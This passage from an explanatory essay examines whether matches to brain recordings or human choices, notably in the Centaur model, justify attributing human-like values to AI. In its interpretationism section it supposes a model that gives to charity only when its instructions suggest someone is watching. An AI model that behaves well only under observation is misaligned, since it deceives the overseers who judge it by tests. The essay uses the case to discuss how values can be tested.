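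Passing a swap test doesn't prove that an algorithm is the only correct description. In the tiny network from *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, both candidate algorithms passed perfectly. The Transmitter also warns of localization illusions, in which an intervention makes a function appear to belong to one part of a network when it doesn't. Silencing every possible group of units is infeasible, because the number of groups doubles with each additional unit and reaches about 10³⁰ in a network of 100 units.

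Neuroscientists have a more basic problem, since they can't record a brain's complete state at one moment and recreate it at another. The patterns that Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues produced in IT come closest, but they covered only about ten sites, and the monkeys weren't making decisions about the images. Lindsay therefore says that finding a mechanism in a network is only indirect evidence that the brain uses the same one.

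That support can become direct if researchers repeat the intervention in an animal. In one study that Lindsay reviews, researchers trained thousands of artificial agents to manipulate an object. By silencing the units that represented the value of a situation or the choice of action, they showed that the agents depended on those units. They then recorded and disrupted neural activity in mice, and found that these representations also emerged in the mouse brain and played a similar role.

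## When would a match justify attributing human-like values to a model?

A value is a person's or system's stable disposition to prefer some outcomes over others, including in new situations. Someone who values honesty tells the truth to strangers as well as friends, and would probably keep doing so in a new job. A single honest answer is weak evidence that someone values honesty, because they could have given the same answer out of fear of punishment.

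Hearing tests provide even less evidence about values. In the masking test, the experimenter assumes that the listener wants to pick the burst of noise that contains the tone, and measures how well she can. Using two bursts also helps keep preferences out of the results. If the experimenter played one burst and asked whether it contained a tone, a listener who hated missing tones would say yes more often than an equally sensitive listener who hated false alarms. Asking which of two bursts contained the tone largely removes that difference.

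A kind listener and a cruel one with equally good hearing should do equally well on the test. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, so passing barely changes the odds that a model has human-like values. The same goes for recognizing objects, since a torturer can recognize a face in pain as well as a nurse can. Failing is slightly more informative, because a system that can't distinguish crying from laughter can't consistently prefer one to the other.

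The auditory system also doesn't set most of a person's preferences. People who lose their hearing usually still love their children. Even a perfect simulation of the auditory system, which is far more than Kurzweil had evidence for, would leave out most of what determines a person's values.

### Learning and steering

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, has a theory of where those values come from, which divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem (*Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, 2022). The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and makes up about 96 percent of human brain volume. Byrnes thinks it starts with no useful knowledge and learns from experience. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose circuits are largely specified by the genome. These circuits make sugar pleasant and injuries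 painful, and Byrnes thinks they also underlie social drives such as the desire for approval. Their signals guide what the learning subsystem learns, much as a reward function guides an AI system in training.

If Byrnes is right, engineers could copy the brain's learning methods and attach different steering circuits. The resulting system might learn science as well as a person does but want very different things. The auditory cortex and the ventral stream both belong to the learning subsystem, so a model of either would leave out the circuits that do the steering. (The boundary doesn't separate hearing from motivation perfectly. The inferior colliculus, which Watts included in his model, is part of the brainstem.)

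One objection is that innate circuits can't explain values in detail, since siblings may disagree about religion or eating meat. Byrnes accepts that experience shapes what adults care about. Copying the steering subsystem would therefore not be enough to copy a particular person's values.

Damage to the cortex can change moral preferences too. Koenigs, Young and colleagues, in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), studied six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area involved in emotion. These patients were unusually willing to approve of personally harming one person to save several others. This shows that the steering subsystem doesn't work alone, but it doesn't refute Byrnes's division, because the cortex may store values it learned under the influence of the steering circuits. Damage to the cortex would then damage those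 values.

Neuroscientists can also object that the cortex isn't a blank slate, because genes guide how its areas connect. Byrnes allows for innate architecture and learning rules, and denies only that the cortex starts out with specific knowledge. That denial is still controversial, but the case against inferring values from a hearing test doesn't depend on it. The case requires only that what a system perceives can vary independently of what it wants.

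### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

A model of human decisions is a better place to look for values, because choices can reveal preferences. The most ambitious example is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on Psych-101, a collection of about 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychological experiments. They wrote out each session as text, including the instructions, what the participant saw, and each choice and its result. They kept Llama's original weights fixed, added new weights equal to 0.15 percent of the original number, and trained the new ones to predict the participants' responses.

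One of the experiments is the two-step task. A participant chooses between two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other one. On arrival, the participant chooses one of two aliens, who may or may not hand over treasure. Suppose a spaceship goes to its unusual destination and the participant finds treasure there. Someone who repeats rewarded actions will choose the same spaceship again, while someone who plans ahead will switch to the spaceship that usually goes to that planet. Most people's choices show a mixture of both strategies.

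The researchers scored each model by averaging −ln *p* over all the choices people made, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each of those choices. Lower scores are better. A model that gave every one of those choices a probability of 64 percent would score about 0.44. The comparison models were Llama without the extra training and cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of task.

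| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three options, after training on similar tasks with two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a domain absent from training | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Centaur beat the cognitive model in all but one of the familiar experiments for which one existed. Its biggest lead, in the task with three options, is less impressive than it looks because the cognitive model there barely beat guessing, which would score about 1.10. Binz and colleagues had set that model's parameters using the most similar experiment in the training data, and the parameters didn't carry over well.

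Centaur also did well on six other kinds of experiment that were not in its training data, including moral decisions and economic games. These results are the most relevant to values, but being able to predict a moral choice is different from being disposed to make it, just as a good pollster can predict how both conservatives and socialists will vote without sharing both groups' views.

In a normal test, Centaur receives a real participant's earlier choices and predicts the next one. In an economic game, a good predictor should predict more generosity after generous choices and more selfishness after selfish ones. When Centaur generated whole sessions of the two-step task by itself, some runs resembled people who plan, some resembled people who repeat rewarded actions, and others fell in between. A model of a population should produce this kind of variety, but it makes it hard to say which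 preferences are Centaur's own, since its most stable behavior is to continue each session the way a participant might.

### What the brain comparison adds

Binz and colleagues also tested whether training on choices had made Llama's internal activity more like the brain's. They used fMRI recordings of 94 people who each made 300 choices in the two-step task. For each person and brain region, they fitted a linear mapping from each model's activity to the recorded responses. Centaur's activity predicted the responses better than Llama's at every layer they compared.

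A second test used brain recordings from five people reading sentences, a task unrelated to the experiments in Psych-101. Pooled over layers, the correlation with brain activity was only 0.007 higher for Centaur than for Llama, with a 95 percent interval from 0.0002 to 0.013. No single layer showed a significant difference. The test was mainly meant to check that the extra training hadn't damaged an existing resemblance, and the results support that.

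The improvement in the two-step task is more interesting, because Centaur was not trained on brain data. But anyone doing the task has to track which planet they are on and whether they just found treasure, and a system that predicts people's choices needs the same information. A linear mapping could pick up this shared information even if the person wants treasure and the model only represents that people want it.

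### Does Centaur use the task?

Several critics suspected that Centaur succeeds by using patterns in people's responses, such as a tendency to press the same key repeatedly, without using much information about the task. Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu argued this in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025). They found that Centaur could outperform specialized models even without a task description, but underperformed in other tasks when they removed the history of choices.

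Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran a similar test on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four tasks when they removed the instructions, and on two when they removed everything except the participants' choices. They also replaced the instructions with an order to choose J every time, whatever else the text contained. Centaur mostly did not follow the order and still predicted people's choices better than the specialized models did.

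Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. Their test with a false instruction to always choose J is weak evidence for this, because the rest of the transcript showed a participant who wasn't doing that. A sensible observer trying to predict that participant would also disregard the instruction. Centaur did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it was using some of the information that Liu and Ding removed.

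In August 2026, a study of smaller models tested the shortcut theory more thoroughly. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 models on Psych-101, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. They then took eight of the models and removed information from the transcripts of 27 experiments in stages. For each stage they calculated

retention = (ln *k* − score with information removed) / (ln *k* − original score)

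where *k* is the number of possible responses and ln *k* is the score for guessing. Retention is 1 if a model predicts as well as before, 0 if it does no better than guessing, and negative if it does worse.

| Information left in the transcript | Average retention |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Choices and the layout of each trial, with vague phrases such as "some points" in place of details | −0.12 |
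| Choices and a minimal list of possible responses | −0.26 |

The models didn't need most of the instructions, but they did need the details of what participants saw and what happened after each choice. This is strong evidence against the idea that such models need only the history of choices. But the negative scores probably exaggerate how much the details matter, because the models had never trained on transcripts with the details blanked out, and unfamiliar text can itself cause bad predictions. Since Oh and Gobet tested their own models rather than Centaur, Centaur may rely on shortcuts more or less than these models do.

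Oh and Gobet found that model size mattered little for familiar experiments. With enough added weights, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion. On 18 new experiments, larger models did much better, and only three of the 14 trained models beat the best model without the extra training. A close match on familiar experiments was therefore a poor guide to performance on new ones. This is a serious problem for inferring values, which by definition have to carry over to new situations.

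### Predicting choices and making them

A model can predict a person's next choice well and still behave unlike a person when it makes the choices itself. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain this with a task in which one of two options pays off 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. The odds reverse after 50 trials, and people usually notice and switch. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right most of the time, because people switch only occasionally, but it will never switch when it makes its own choices.

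When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play, it adapted only weakly after the reversal, and in some runs it kept choosing the option that no longer gave rewards. Llama without the extra training predicted choices less well but adapted more normally. The baseline for this task was a simple learning model, not a group of people. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where people discover a sorting rule and notice when it changes, Centaur made many more errors than people did.

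The studies seem to disagree about a third task, in which people choose between two options either once or six times. People explore the less certain option more when they have six choices, because they have time to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur explored about as much as people did and earned a similar amount, 54.1 points compared with 52.8. Namazova and colleagues found that it didn't reproduce the effect of having more choices left. The two teams calculated different statistics, and a model can earn about as much as people on average while making a different pattern of choices.

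These failures matter more for attributing values than errors in predicting the next key press. Someone who wants rewards should stop choosing an option that no longer provides them, whatever happened earlier in the experiment. In the runs where Centaur never switched, "wants rewards" is a poor description of its behavior, even though it predicted reward-seeking participants' choices well.

In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues welcome Psych-101 as a resource but argue that Centaur has not faced severe tests, meaning tests it would probably fail if it were wrong. They also point out that it lacks basic human limits and report that it behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, its short-term memory and reaction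 times differed considerably from people's.

Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur could predict people's reaction times. The results are compatible because they calculated how uncertain Centaur's predictions were, rather than measuring how long it took, and found that people responded more slowly when the uncertainty was greater. A model's uncertainty can therefore indicate which choices people find hard, even if those choices aren't harder for the model.

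### The developers' next study

The same group's next large study, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), addresses the worry about overfitting, though it wasn't written as an answer to these critics. The group assembled a larger collection, Psych-201, with data from 208,021 people. Centaur predicted choices better than its base model did on tasks that were in neither Centaur's training data nor the earlier collection, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). So some of what Centaur learned carries over to new experiments, although this doesn't show how it behaves when it makes the choices itself.

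Developers first train an ordinary language model to predict text and then train it further to follow instructions, reason or process images. The study's main finding was that all three kinds of further training made models worse at predicting human responses. The decline was larger in newer models. Within the Qwen family, for example, training to follow instructions reduced predictive performance by 0.02 standard deviations in the second generation and by 0.16 in version 3.5.

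The likely reason is that this training rewards correct and helpful answers, whereas people make mistakes. Binz and colleagues distinguish resemblance to human behavior from compliance with human values, and the two can conflict. A model that imitated human choices perfectly would sometimes cheat in economic games, as some people do, so a model that always acted on the values people profess would be a bad imitation.

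The researchers also gave models information about individual participants, including their age, education, nationality and questionnaire results. This barely affected how well the models predicted those individuals, changing the scores by at most 0.02 standard deviations. Values differ from person to person, so a model that captures the average participant may not have captured any particular person's values.

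### A score for cognitive plausibility

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, accuse Centaur's supporters of an "ascription fallacy", in which someone sees a system perform like a person and concludes that it works like one. To keep the two apart, they give Centaur separate scores for structure, generality and performance in the two-step task:

plausibility = 0.5 × 0.17 + 0.25 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.42

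The low score for structure comes from four requirements based on theories of human learning. Centaur meets only one, retaining information between a choice and its result. It fails the requirement for human-like memory limits because it can draw on thousands of earlier words. It fails the one for learning during the task because its weights stay fixed, and the one for planning because it has no explicit component that calculates where each spaceship is likely to go.

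Some of these judgments are debatable. Centaur's predictions change as the transcript grows, which is a kind of learning even if the weights don't change. A network can also represent probabilities in its activity without a separate component for them. Centaur's general design can't show whether it does this, but swapping internal states between runs could test it. The requirements also depend on the purpose. Human memory limits are important in a model of how people decide, but a person with an extraordinary memory can still have ordinary human values.

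Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to show that other language models could match Centaur without training on Psych-101. The best of them, based on Llama 4 Maverick, scored about 0.54 in the two-step task, close to Centaur's 0.51 (lower is better). But these models had access to a file listing which aliens would provide treasure on each trial. When the researchers removed the current trial's rewards, the score rose to 0.669, close to the 0.693 that guessing would give. The near-match is therefore weak evidence about whether Centaur's ability is easy to reproduce.

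Their fMRI comparison has a similar problem. General-purpose models generated patterns of activity across 14 brain regions that correlated at up to 0.93 with human recordings. But the instructions included an example of such a pattern, so the models may mostly have reproduced the example. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against comparing the figure directly with Centaur's, which peaked at about 0.37. The result does show that a high correlation with brain data can be easy to obtain.

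Their general argument doesn't depend on these experiments. Centaur was trained to match human choices, so a match is expected whatever mechanism it uses. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further and describes Centaur as a step toward a unified model of behavior without cognition, because the same method could fit data from almost any source with statistical regularities. Oh and Gobet are more modest about their own models, proposing to use them to estimate how predictable people's choices are. This estimate gives psychologists a target for theories that do specify a mechanism.

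### Are values patterns or causes?

Whether the wrong mechanism would disqualify a model from having values depends partly on what values are. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that beliefs and desires are patterns in behavior. *The Intentional Stance* (1987) describes how to predict what a system will do by assuming that it is rational, working out what it ought to believe and want, and expecting it to act accordingly. In Dennett's view, if this works reliably over a wide range of situations, the system really has those beliefs and desires. Philosophers call views of this kind interpretationist.

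Dennett's example of a chess program shows why he didn't look for desires among a machine's parts. A programmer remarked that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was accurate and useful for predicting the program's moves, although the code contained no such rule. The tendency emerged from many other rules working together.

For an interpretationist, the mechanism still matters because it helps predict what a system will do next. Suppose two models give money to charity in every test. One does so whenever a gift would help someone, and the other does so whenever its instructions suggest that somebody is watching. The tests may not reveal this difference, but examining the models' internal states might, which would give researchers a reason to test them with instructions that don't suggest anyone is watching. If the second model then kept the money, the interpretationist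 would conclude that it had never valued helping people.

Other philosophers think that a value has to be the right kind of internal cause of behavior. Donald Davidson argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that a person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. A man may love his aunt and also hope to inherit her house. If he visits her only because of that hope, his visits don't express his love, even if he is affectionate when he arrives. On this view, a model whose choices match a generous person's is generous only if something like concern for others produces those choices.

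The two positions can disagree even about systems that would behave identically in every possible situation, so no behavioral experiment could resolve that disagreement. Block's conversation machine is a problem case for interpretationists because it could say all the right things about kindness by looking them up.

In practice, though, interpretationists and causal theorists both need evidence from new situations. Interpretationists need it because a pattern that holds only in familiar tests isn't a stable preference. Causal theorists need it because concern for others and a desire to impress an audience can produce the same choices in familiar situations but different choices in new ones. Both can also use interventions. If a model seems to share money because it represents another person's need, changing that representation should change how much it shares. For Centaur, the most useful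 evidence would come from letting it choose for itself in unfamiliar dilemmas and checking whether one consistent set of preferences predicts its choices.

### Do human-like representations help a model learn values?

A model without human values might learn them more easily if it already represents the world in a human-like way. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023). They asked people to judge the morality of actions described in short texts, and how similar the actions were to each other. Artificial agents then repeatedly chose actions and received rewards based on the moral judgments. Agents that represented similarity more as people did learned better and chose fewer harmful actions while learning. The result also held for other values, including honesty and fairness.

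An agent that receives a penalty for slapping someone has to guess which other actions are bad. If it represents slapping as similar to kicking, it will avoid kicking too. If it groups slapping with clapping, because both involve a moving hand, it will learn the wrong lesson and may discover that kicking is bad only after kicking someone.

This is some of the best evidence that representational similarity is relevant to values, but the values came from the rewards. An agent with the same human-like representations would learn just as efficiently from rewards with the signs reversed, and after being rewarded for slapping, it would quickly generalize to kicking. Finding that a network represents actions as people do is therefore a reason to expect it to learn human values well from good examples, but it doesn't show that the network has learned them.

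More similarity may not always help, either. *Alignment with Human Representations Supports Robust Few-Shot Learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) compared how well 491 vision models learned from a few examples. Models that were very similar or very dissimilar to people did better than those in between. The study concerned images, so it's unclear whether the same pattern applies to learning values, but the result is a reason not to assume that each small gain in similarity makes a model's values easier to shape.

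### Brain emulation

A match would be the strongest evidence of human-like values in a whole brain emulation, a proposed computer reproduction of a particular person's brain. The emulation would include the steering circuits as well as the cortex. Its preferences would also come from the structure of the brain rather than from training to imitate someone's choices, so a match in behavior would be much harder to explain without human-like values.

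An emulation would still need testing, because a scan might miss something important. Linssen and Koene (2025) discuss functional tests, which judge an emulation's fidelity by what it does. One way to test values would be to give the emulation and the original person the same unfamiliar dilemmas. The noise ceiling for this test is how often the person gives the same answer when asked again. If she made the same choice 85 percent of the time a month later, an emulation that agreed with her about that often would reach the ceiling.

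The tests would also have to vary the person's condition and continue for some time. Hunger, fear and lack of sleep all affect what people choose, partly through hormones and other chemicals that a map of connections between neurons doesn't show. An emulation that leaves these chemicals out might answer a questionnaire as the person would, but behave very differently from them after a week of stress.

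A 2026 dispute over a fruit fly illustrates the difficulty on a much smaller scale. The company Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body and presented the result as an upload, a label critics thought was unjustified. The approach builds on *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), in which Shiu and colleagues turned a map of an adult fly's brain into a network of more than 125,000 simple simulated neurons. The network correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond to sugar and help start feeding, which is a real achievement because the researchers hadn't trained it to imitate feeding.

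Walking around a virtual world is weaker evidence. To the extent that separate controllers produce the leg movements, lifelike steps are evidence about those controllers and not about the brain model. Responding to sugar doesn't establish that a simulated fly has a fly's preferences either. A starved fly will accept a weaker sugar solution than a well-fed fly will, partly because dopamine makes its taste neurons more sensitive. A good test would be to simulate starvation and see whether the simulated fly's choices changed in the same way. A model with no equivalent of hunger would fail this test even if it reproduced the fly's wiring perfectly.

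In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that work on whole brain emulation could lead first to neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without reproducing a person. Byrnes's theory suggests that if the cortex's learning methods are easier to copy than the circuits behind compassion and guilt, engineers could build a system with human-level abilities but no human motives.

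A system that resembles the cortex but lacks human motives wouldn't necessarily be dangerous. Human motives include cruelty and ambition, and engineers might find a safer set. But they would have to choose what to reward the system for, and they couldn't judge that choice by how closely the system resembled the cortex. They could use hearing tests to confirm that its auditory cortex worked, but to find out what it valued, they would have to study how the rewards had shaped it and what it did when it had a real choice.
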